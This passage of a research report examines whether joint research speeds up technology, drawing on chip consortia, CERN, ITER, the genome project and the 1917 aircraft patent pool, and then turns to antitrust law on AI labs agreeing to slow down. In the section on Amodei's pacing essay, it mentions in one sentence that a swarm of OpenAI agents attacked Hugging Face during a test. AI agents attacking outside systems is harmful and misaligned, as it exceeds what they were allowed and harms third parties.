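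Japan's trade ministry, METI, links the VLSI project to the rise in Japan's share of the world chip market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. But that rise doesn't show how much the joint laboratory contributed. According to the National Academies, there was virtually no such collaboration in the Japanese chip industry during the 1980s, so companies made much of the gain separately. According to Fujimura's *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, Japan launched many consortia on the VLSI model in the 1990s, when the industry was in a slump. If governments start consortia when an industry is already in trouble, its later decline doesn't prove that consortia are harmful.

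Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and built machines that did this with many processors at once. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that the project had already moved far from its founders' plans. A 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry didn't want its technology. The government offered the software free to anyone.

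Some researchers judge Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project less harshly. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was meant to do basic research for the world, not to make Japanese companies more competitive. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, find that it spread new knowledge and that a temporary institute worked well in Japan, where researchers rarely changed employers. They still doubt that it was a good model for future projects.

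The results probably differed largely because of how much people knew at the start. By the mid-1970s, engineers already had several ideas for making denser chips, and the VLSI project could test them against a clear target. The Fifth Generation project had to guess which kind of computing would matter ten years later. Its failure didn't delay computing overall, because companies elsewhere were working on other kinds of machine. If a pool included every serious competitor, none would be left outside to pursue other approaches if the pool chose the wrong one.

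### CERN, ITER and the Human Genome Project

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists largely because its members wanted accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Setting it up took almost four and a half years, from the public proposal in December 1949 until all twelve founding states had ratified the convention, according to Seifert's blog history of its founding.

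CERN worked quickly once it existed. Its Proton Synchrotron reached full energy in November 1959, about eight months before a similar American accelerator at Brookhaven. CERN was fast partly because physicists at Brookhaven, a rival laboratory, had told its planners about the key design idea in 1952.

CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and later set a completion date of 2005. The machine cost more than 4 billion Swiss francs and first ran in September 2008, but a fault stopped it after nine days and it didn't restart until November 2009. The United States had cancelled its own larger collider in 1993, after spending about $2 billion. A joint project can therefore be late and still finish first, if shared costs and treaty commitments keep it going. CERN is an imperfect model for a "CERN for AI", though, because its members don't sell particle physics to customers and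 so lose little by sharing it. CERN also deliberately pays for some duplication. Two teams with different detectors found the Higgs boson in 2012, and each checked the other's result.

In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in 2016. In 2024, ITER's management presented a schedule in which research operations start in 2034. Cost estimates now exceed €20 billion.

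Much of the trouble comes from divided control. The members contribute mostly finished parts instead of money, because each wants its own industry to learn how to build them. Europe and South Korea both make sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, for example, and six members made superconducting cable for one set of magnets. The central organisation has to fit everything together but doesn't control the members' suppliers or budgets. When some vessel sections arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned, repairs held up assembly.

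But nobody has built such a reactor before, so ITER might have been late under a single owner too. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser for fusion research, belongs to one government and still opened in 2009, about seven years late and at roughly three times its original cost. ITER's delay is much longer, so divided control is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the delay it caused.

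The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year public effort to read all human DNA, with a budget of about $3 billion. Laboratories in several countries divided the work and agreed in 1996 to publish new sequences within a day. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and an equipment company announced a private rival, soon named Celera, that planned to finish in three years for about $300 million.

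The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded part of the public project, increased its support within days. In September 1998 the project's leaders moved their target date for finishing from 2005 to 2003 and planned a rough draft for 2001. Six months later they moved the draft up to spring 2000. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, though some hard-to-read regions were still missing.

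The Human Genome Project is probably the clearest case of a rival speeding up a joint project, because its timetable changed so soon after Celera appeared. But there were other causes. Much faster sequencing machines came on sale at about the same time, and two of the public project's leading scientists had already proposed a quicker, rougher sequence in the mid-1990s. Celera also used the public data, so its speed doesn't show how fast a secretive company would have been alone. The economist Heidi Williams found that Celera's temporary restrictions on its data reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by roughly 20–30%.

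### When has cooperation sped work up?

None of the company studies measured when a particular technology arrived. The evidence fits the following claims, but better data could disprove any of them.

- Cooperation brings a result forward when no single member would pay for the necessary experiment. This is wrong if such projects usually finish no earlier than the richest member could have managed alone a few years later.
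- Consortia reach their goals more often when they start with a measurable target and several methods to test. Someone could check this by grading the founding plans of Japan's 237 consortia and comparing the grades with the results.
- Companies gain most from partners with similar technology and different customers. The evidence for similar technology is fairly good. The evidence for different customers is weak, and a larger sample might show that direct competitors gain just as much.
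- When many parts must fit into one machine, a project finishes closer to its schedule if one body controls both the design and the money. This claim doesn't extend to ordinary consortia, since centralised management made no clear difference in Japan.
- A joint project moves faster when a credible outside rival appears, and slows down when the rival leaves. To test this, one would compare changes in the timetables of projects that had the same equipment but didn't all face a new rival.

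## Did the 1917 aircraft patent pool speed up aviation?

The patent pool that American aircraft makers formed in 1917 probably did little to speed up aviation. It ended an expensive legal dispute, but the First World War was the main cause of the surge in production that followed. Members of a patent pool license their patents to one another but do not have to do research together.

### When many owners charge more than one

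A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents with several owners, each of whom must grant a licence before anyone can sell a product. In *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, Shapiro (2001) draws on an 1838 argument by the economist Augustin Cournot to argue that separate owners of the patents a product needs will together charge more than a single owner of them all would.

Suppose manufacturers would build 1,000 aircraft a year if they paid no royalties, and one fewer for every dollar of royalty on each aircraft.

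| Owners of necessary patents | Royalty each owner charges | Total royalty per aircraft | Aircraft built | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $500 | 500 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $333 | $667 | 333 | $222,000 |
| 5 | $167 | $833 | 167 | $139,000 |

When one patent owner raises its royalty, manufacturers build fewer aircraft. The other owners lose money too, but the owner raising its royalty ignores their loss. Economists call the result royalty stacking. If the five owners formed a pool and charged a combined royalty of $500, they would earn more and manufacturers would build three times as many aircraft.

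The patents in this example are complements, because each is useless without the others. Pooling has the opposite effect on substitutes. If either of two patents were enough to build an aircraft, separate owners would undercut each other until the royalty was close to zero, whereas a pool could charge $500 and halve production. Shapiro therefore recommends licensing complementary patents as a package, but not substitutes.

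It can be hard to tell whether a pool's patents are substitutes or complements. In 2004 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole proposed letting every member also license its own patents outside the pool. If the patents are substitutes, members will undercut the pool and force its high price down. Manufacturers would still buy from the pool if the patents are complements, because licences bought separately would cost $667 in the example with two owners.

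### The Wrights, Curtiss and the government

Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew in 1903 and received an American patent in 1906. They kept their aircraft level by twisting its wings, but their patent claimed any system that moved the outer parts of the two wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder, used hinged flaps instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909, and in 1914 an appeals court ruled that their patent covered his flaps. By 1915 all aircraft used flaps, and in 1916 Curtiss received a patent on a flying boat that had them, according to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988).

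Twisting wings and hinged flaps were substitute inventions, but the court's broad reading of the Wright patent made the two companies' patents complements, because a manufacturer that used flaps might now need rights to both.

Curtiss made a small change to his controls on the advice of a lawyer who had defended Henry Ford in a similar case, so the Wright company had to sue him again. Orville, the surviving brother, sold the company. Its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 for every aircraft that other firms built, and sometimes received it.

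In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement because some firms hesitated to take military contracts while Wright-Martin might sue them. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government body, proposed a pool that spring. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, Wright-Martin wanted a 5% royalty and NACA offered 1.25%. Wright-Martin resisted until Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take over the patents. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to the pool in June and immediately received military contracts worth millions of dollars.

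### What the members agreed

The manufacturers set up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association in July 1917 to run the pool. Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of each $200, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. Wright-Martin would be paid until it had received $2 million or its patent expired. Curtiss would then receive $175 per aircraft until it too had received $2 million or its patent expired. The members soon halved the royalty after newspapers attacked the pool as an "aircraft trust" and the navy secretary again raised the possibility of taking the patents.

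Members could use all of each other's other patents on aircraft structures for free, including future ones. Bittlingmayer explains that the agreement had to cover future patents because otherwise each firm would have kept its new inventions out, hoping to charge for them while using everyone else's for free, and the pool would have fallen apart. A firm that left the pool had to leave its existing patents in it.

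The members made an exception for patents of "striking character", for radical departures from earlier practice and for inventions that had cost a lot to develop. Three arbitrators decided which patents qualified and how much members should pay for them. By 1935 the pool contained 750 patents. Between 1929 and 1935, owners requested payment for 159 of them, and the arbitrators granted it for 51 and refused it for 87. Members had paid $4.36 million in royalties by 1933. The Wright and Curtiss companies received $2 million each, and all other patent owners received $360,000 in total.

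Even firms that own good patents can benefit from sharing them freely. Suppose three firms each own a patent worth $1 million to each of the other two. Each firm gains $2 million if they all share freely. Charging royalties would prevent some worthwhile uses, and if that wasted a quarter of the value, each firm would gain $1.5 million on average.

The Justice Department sued the association and 20 companies in 1972, arguing that the pool weakened competition in research. One official called the pool "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The companies gave it up in a 1975 settlement, although government inquiries had repeatedly cleared it.

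### Had patents held American aviation back?

In the traditional account, the Wright patent held back American aircraft makers until the government intervened. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* follows this account and reports that production rose from 83 aircraft in 1916 to 11,950 in 1918, after the pool formed. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject this account. They argue that manufacturers faced no patent barriers in a market dominated by government demand, and that officials invented the problem to obtain patents cheaply.

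The rise in production is poor evidence that the pool helped, because the United States also entered the war in April 1917. Its military aviation staff grew from 311 in 1916 to 195,023 in 1918. After the war, production fell to 263 aircraft in 1922, although the pool was still in place. These figures come from *The Anti Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016), which largely supports Katznelson and Howells.

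The royalties were also too small to explain the surge. Katznelson and Howells put the pool's payment to the owner of the Wright patent at about 1% of an aircraft's price in their summary, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014). If that payment was the $135, the $1,000 that Wright-Martin had demanded was about 7% of the price. A saving of that size could not have raised production more than a hundredfold. The patent could have done more harm by preventing firms from building aircraft at all.

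There is little sign that the pool sped up aviation. A court ordered Curtiss to stop building aircraft in January 1910, but a higher court suspended the order within six months. When he lost for good in 1914, he changed his design and kept building. From 1909 to 1917 he sold 232 aircraft to the American military, while the Wright company sold 26. Under a 1910 law and a 1914 court ruling, patent owners could seek money for aircraft built for the government but could not stop production. That protection was less secure than it looked, because the Supreme Court took it away from contractors in 1918 and Congress had to restore it. Firms that hesitated in 1917 may therefore have had good reason.

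Evidence on new firms is hard to interpret. Barnett cites a count of at least 23 new aircraft makers in 1909, 64 in 1911 and 19 in 1914. But a 1913 directory listed only 13 American producers, so most of the newcomers must have been very small or short-lived. The fall in new makers after 1911 might reflect the lawsuits or the end of an early craze. The whole country made 49 aircraft in 1914, according to *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015).

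Barnett notes that aircraft patents increased during the lawsuits, which does not suggest that inventors had given up. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, which summarises Katznelson and Howells' evidence, adds that production and investment rose before 1917. Mowery objects that most of their evidence on growth comes from 1914 to 1916, when the war in Europe had already raised demand. He also thinks they ignore how far the United States had fallen behind. Curtiss won an international air race in 1909, but by 1913 the country had no aircraft fit to enter it, and no American-designed fighter fought in the war.

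Patents could be part of the reason America lagged in aviation, since German courts rejected the Wright patent and French courts never fully settled the case. But military spending is a more obvious explanation. Between 1908 and 1913, Germany and France each spent $22 million on military aviation, while the United States spent $430,000. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers* (2015), accepts that America was far behind but finds little solid evidence that the lawsuits had any serious effect.

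Mowery thinks the surviving evidence cannot separate the effect of the patents from that of low military spending. That seems right for small effects, but the evidence makes it hard to believe that patents nearly stopped American aviation, or that only the government could have ended the dispute. Wright-Martin reportedly tried to merge with Curtiss in 1916 and gave up because it feared antitrust law. The pool may have brought a settlement forward by a few years, and it certainly made the settlement cheaper for the government.

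### Did the pool weaken the reward for inventing?

A firm that must share its patents for free has less reason to invent. Suppose an improvement costs $150,000 to develop and is worth $100,000 to the firm that makes it and $20,000 to each of five competitors. If the firm can charge for licences, it can earn up to $200,000, so the improvement may be worth developing. In a pool with free licences, it would lose $50,000. Joint ventures with separate budgets have the same weakness. The aircraft pool's arbitrators could have solved this problem by awarding such a firm more than $50,000, but they turned down most of the claims they decided.

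Katznelson and Howells point out that patenting fell after 1917 and that aircraft sales grew little for a decade. They suggest, only as a hypothesis for further research, that the pool may have depressed innovation. The military had cancelled contracts worth more than $100 million by the end of 1918, which would have hurt sales under any patent system. Firms in a free pool also have less reason to patent what they invent, so patenting can fall more than invention does.

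Aircraft improved rapidly while the pool existed. The Douglas DC-3, introduced in 1936, cost nearly 50% less to operate than a leading airliner of ten years earlier. Companies also kept competing hard. Douglas's share of the American passenger fleet rose from nothing in 1932 to 93% in 1944, then fell to 27% in 1965. This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the pool, but it counts against the idea that the members had agreed to stop competing through better aircraft.

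The pool probably had a small effect because patents mattered little to aircraft makers after the Wrights. Mowery describes the DC-3 as a skilful combination of many improvements, with no single patent covering the whole design. NACA had supported the research behind several of those improvements. Between the wars, the military often gave production contracts to firms other than the designer, whatever patents the designer held. After 1945 the government paid for more than 80% of the aerospace industry's research. Firms kept their advantage through know-how, such as predicting how thousands of parts would work together. They rarely patented this know-how, and competitors found it hard to copy.

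If the pool had strongly discouraged patenting, companies should have patented more once it ended. Mowery looked at Boeing's patents relative to its research spending from 1976 to 2012 and found no compelling evidence of such a change. This is a weak test because it covers only one company and the data begin after the pool ended.

### What other patent pools did

The first American patent pool, which covered sewing machines from 1856 to 1877, seems to have done more harm. In *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation*, Lampe and Moser studied patents and innovations by new firms, and their results suggest that the pool discouraged innovation in the technology it covered. Inventors turned to inferior alternatives that didn't compete directly with the pool, probably because an outsider who improved the pool's technology risked a lawsuit from all its members together. Mowery reports that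 the members also patented more in fields outside the pool.

In *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2016), Lampe and Moser examined pools in 20 American industries during the 1930s, when the government relaxed antitrust enforcement under the New Deal. They compared the change in patenting in the technical fields the pools covered with the change in other fields, so that a general boom or slump would not distort the result. Patenting fell by 14% relative to other fields for each additional patent in a pool. For example, if patenting in other fields rose from 100 to 120 a year, a similar field with one pooled patent would reach only about 103.

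In their 2012 draft, Lampe and Moser estimated that patenting fell by 16% after a pool formed, and traced the fall to pools that combined competing firms' substitute technologies, as the theory would predict. This limits what the study can tell us about aircraft, because the two main aircraft patents had become complements. Patenting might also have fallen partly because pool members no longer bothered to apply. But Lampe and Moser found a similar pattern in patent citations, which are a better measure of an invention's importance than a simple patent count.

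Oil refining is a more encouraging case. Barnett lists eight pools or groups of pools that companies formed voluntarily between 1921 and 1939. From 1913 to 1938, the capacity of a typical unit for breaking heavy oil into petrol rose from 88.5 barrels a day to 6,750. Royalties on the main processes fell from 17 cents a barrel in 1913 to 4 cents in 1955. But refiners could choose between several competing processes, so competition may have contributed as much to these improvements as the pools did.

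### Would a pool help frontier AI labs?

Patents don't seem to prevent one frontier lab from doing what another can. Google patented the transformer, but its competitors have built their main products on transformers. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce because its owner can't see what happens inside a rival's data centre, and it requires publishing the method. Labs will usually prefer secrecy, much as aircraft makers kept a design secret until the aircraft appeared and then relied on the time a competitor needed to copy it.

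Secrets, computing power and experienced staff are more important barriers than patents. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A patent pool would not give a lab its rivals' training data, chips or researchers, so it would probably do little to speed up frontier research. Patents could become more important if companies that hold many of them start to demand royalties. Wright-Martin pressed its claims hardest when large military orders were on the way, and AI companies' fast-growing revenue could attract patent claims in the same way.

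A pool of unpatented know-how could matter much more than a patent pool, but it would be harder to run. A patent already describes the invention, so a patent pool only has to grant permission to use it. To pool know-how, AI labs would have to hand over code and records of their experiments, including failed ones. Some skills are hard to write down, so the labs would probably also have to lend each other researchers, as SEMATECH's members did.

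AI labs that pooled their research would also have to check that everyone contributed. Aircraft makers' patents were public, but a lab could share its ordinary findings and keep the best for itself. Independent auditors could compare a lab's contributions with its training records. The auditors would need to be good enough researchers to notice what was missing, and every lab would have to trust them with its secrets.

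The aircraft pool suggests one way to pay for contributions. Labs could share most findings for free, and arbitrators could set a price for the exceptional ones. These arbitrators would have to be more generous than the aircraft pool's, because a lab that expects a poor award can keep its finding secret. Sharing the cost of experiments would also help, for the same reason as in a joint venture.

Leaving would be the hardest part of an AI pool to regulate. An aircraft maker that left the patent pool could not take its patents with it, and it still needed licences for other firms' later inventions. An AI lab could join, learn its rivals' best methods and leave with them. The members could share findings in stages, or require a large deposit that a lab would lose if it left early. But they could not undo a leak to outsiders. Trade secret law protects a method only while it remains secret, so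 one careless member could wipe out all the others' lead.

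## When does research cooperation become an agreement to slow down, and what does the law allow?

Research cooperation becomes an agreement to slow down when the participants also agree on how soon or how far to use what they learn. American and European law allow a lot of joint research between competitors. An agreement between AI labs to limit the pace of their work would be much riskier legally, though no court has ruled on one.

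### Carmakers that held back cleaner cars

American carmakers began working together on air pollution in the 1950s, when Los Angeles was suffering from smog. They exchanged research through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had also agreed to install new controls only on a date they had all accepted, and not to seek publicity for being ahead of one another.

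According to the Justice Department, the carmakers agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and under state law that approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

After a grand jury investigated the allegations, the department brought a civil suit instead of criminal charges. The companies settled before trial, within the year, without admitting anything. The settlement banned them from agreeing to delay controls and opened the shared patents to everyone for free.

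The evidence is better in a later German case, because the companies confessed. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about AdBlue, a urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner, but the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and the distances cars could drive between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company then had little reason to fear that the others would clean exhaust better than the law required.

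In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the arrangement to the Commission. The Commission had never before treated an agreement purely about technical development as a cartel. It told the companies that it had no competition concerns about their work on standardising the AdBlue filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing shared dosing software.

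In both cases, the problem was that the companies agreed to limit what they would do with their research. Such a limit can also mislead regulators, who judge what is possible partly by what the best company achieves. Clubic reports a similar warning about AI from Roger Alford, a former second-in-command of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He thinks labs that agreed not to introduce safety measures could be accused of manipulating quality.

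The carmakers' agreements exposed outsiders to more pollution, whereas an agreement among AI labs to slow down would aim to protect outsiders. But in both cases, competitors agree to do less than they could.

### Do research ventures help companies collude?

Two cases can't show how often cooperation goes wrong. Economists have looked for wider evidence that joint research helps companies collude when they sell their products.

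Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* uses a change in American policy to test whether companies use research joint ventures to collude. In 1993 the Justice Department began to guarantee leniency to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. This made collusion riskier but did not change the research benefits of joint ventures. If companies formed ventures only for research, the new policy should not have affected those ventures.

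Goeree and Helland studied ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 and estimated that the policy made companies 27–34% less likely to join one, depending on the industry. Goeree published a revised version in 2022 under the name Sovinsky, so the two papers are a single piece of evidence. The result suggests that some ventures helped companies collude, but anything else that made ventures less attractive after 1993 could also explain the drop.

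In *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts used market shares to look for collusion in research ventures. Members whose costs fall because of a venture can charge less and take customers from outsiders, but they lose customers if they use the venture to keep prices high, so a fall in their market share is a sign of collusion. The researchers found this sign where direct competitors belonged to several ventures together, whereas ventures between companies that didn't compete made their members more efficient.

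Frontier labs compete directly and now meet in several bodies at once, so this result gives some reason to watch them. However, neither study measured whether members slowed their research. The market-share test also depends on customers being able to switch to companies outside the pool, so it wouldn't work on a pool that included every serious AI company.

### What American law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge agreements in two ways. Price fixing, limits on output and a few other practices are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

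A restriction can be legal if it is a reasonably necessary part of a useful joint project. If three labs test a new model together and its owner agrees not to release it until the test ends, the delay serves the test. If the labs instead cap the computing power each may use for training, and do nothing else together, the cap looks much more like a plain limit on output.

Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price because it believed that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that courts applying the rule of reason ask how an agreement affects competition and cannot accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Much of the case for pacing AI is also an argument that competition is dangerous. The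 law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict competition.

Some specialists are less pessimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the labs made their position harder by calling for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that slowed releases only as a consequence.

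The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gives joint research some protection from antitrust law, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to judge research ventures by the rule of reason. If a venture's members notify the government within 90 days of their agreement and are later found to have broken antitrust law, they owe their victims only the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that loss.

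The Act doesn't protect a venture's members when they exchange information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't require. It also doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information. An agreement to slow all of a lab's capability research would fit these terms poorly, unlike SEMATECH, which let its members run their own research as they liked.

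Companies also used to have guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2000. In most cases, the agencies promised not to challenge a research collaboration for its effect on innovation if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar research. A collaboration among three frontier labs might have met that condition, but one that included all the serious competitors could not have.

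The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chair of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies were still working on a new version in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

For safety work, the most useful guidance is probably a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by both federal antitrust agencies. The agencies told companies they could share technical information about threats, such as attack signatures and defenses, without much antitrust risk. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, describes the statement as a good model for sharing weaknesses in AI systems. But it doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates. Such guidance also covers only how the agencies plan to act, so private plaintiffs and state governments can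 still sue.

### What European law allows

The European Union automatically exempts research agreements between competitors from its ban on anticompetitive agreements if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25% and all members have access to the results. Members may agree not to do separate research in the same field during the project, but they lose the exemption if this restriction continues afterwards or covers unrelated fields. An agreement between the largest AI labs would probably exceed the 25% limit.

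Larger agreements can still be legal, but the companies must show that the benefits outweigh the harm, that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, that every restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement between companies with more than 95% of Europe's washing-machine sales to stop making or importing the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

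That decision is the nearest thing to a precedent for pacing, because competitors jointly withdrew products and the Commission counted benefits to people who never bought a washing machine. Labs would find it much harder to quantify the benefits of slowing down, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI disaster as confidently as the Commission could calculate the electricity saved by a better machine. The Commission might also be unsympathetic. The EU's competition chief argued in September 2026 that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

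### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, for two reasons (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

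Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would first give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that others could check its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which needs no agreement with competitors. Amodei accepted that parts of the second step were "legally challenging", and asked the US government for what he called a narrow waiver "for certain kinds of safety conversations".

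Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the labs needn't wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

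Amodei and Lehane may have been referring to different kinds of talks. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, interprets the request as one for a waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on pace. If so, Lehane's claim that safety talks are already legal is compatible with Amodei's claim that his plan needs government help.

Stanley Woodward, who was running the US Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows some cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq, which collected their views, adds that a coordinated slowdown may raise greater concerns than one company's decision to pace itself.

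Critics saw the request as an attempt to protect the leading companies. Ferguson said that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation can keep newcomers out. He didn't name Anthropic and stressed that this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, made a similar argument about the cost of compliance.

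Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on the rule. If every developer had to pay $50 million a year for audits, a lab with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would slow the leaders first and give others time to catch up. A waiver would probably help the leaders most if it let them write the rules, choose the auditors and decide who may join.

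On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. Their main evidence is that the heads of the three companies other than Anthropic publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. According to Huamani (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to "collective restraint". In early November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reported no ruling.

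The subscribers will probably struggle to win. They must show that the companies reached an agreement, and several executives saying they like an idea may not amount to one. They must also show how they were harmed. According to Legal 500, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search would otherwise have existed. A court in Michigan dismissed a suit that accused oil companies of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), the court considered most of the alleged harm too indirect and found too little legal support for claims based on reduced innovation.

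Those rulings suggest that private plaintiffs find it hard to win damages for technology that arrives late. The rulings don't make a slowdown agreement legal, and the government doesn't have to prove that particular customers lost money. Clubic points out that even an investigation that finds nothing could take years and require millions of pages of documents.

Labs can slow down together more safely by asking for a law. American competitors may lobby jointly for rules that would restrict them all, and companies that obey a legal limit on the pace of development don't need an agreement with their rivals. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

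The government could also sponsor an agreement without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets it organise voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and protects companies that follow them from antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would be very different, since the Act exists mainly to increase supply. The president has also opposed slowing AI down.

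### Sharing safety, sharing capabilities and agreeing on pace

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if one separates the different things that labs might do together.

| What the labs do | Example | Likely effect on the pace of capabilities | Position in American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Warn each other of a trick that defeats a model's safeguards | Small | Usually legal if they leave out prices, costs and plans |
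| Share capability findings | Exchange training methods and the results of failed experiments | Faster if they keep spending, possibly slower if they spend less | Rule of reason, with lower damages if they register a joint venture |
| Agree on pace | Cap the computing power each lab uses for training | Slower, if the labs comply | Risk of per se illegality unless the government requires or exempts it |

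Safety research and capabilities research overlap in practice. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Labs that are warned that a model can break into computer networks can prepare, but they also learn what is now possible. Sharing safety findings can therefore speed up capabilities a little, even when nobody intends it to.

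A safety standard can also slow labs down. If labs agree that every new model must pass a test, and the test takes two months, they have accepted a delay of up to two months without agreeing on a speed. A court would probably look at whether the test needs to take that long. If the labs then agree to wait six months, or to stop making the test faster, their standard starts to resemble the German carmakers' agreement on tank sizes.

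### Cooperation that exists or is planned

The Frontier Model Forum is the longest-running joint body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It funds safety research and publishes recommended practices. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about threats, weaknesses in their models, and potentially dangerous capabilities. The Forum doesn't pool capability research or set a pace, so most of its work belongs in the first row of the table.

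The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals with how each company checks its own models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Its terms, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets them out, have four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
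- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

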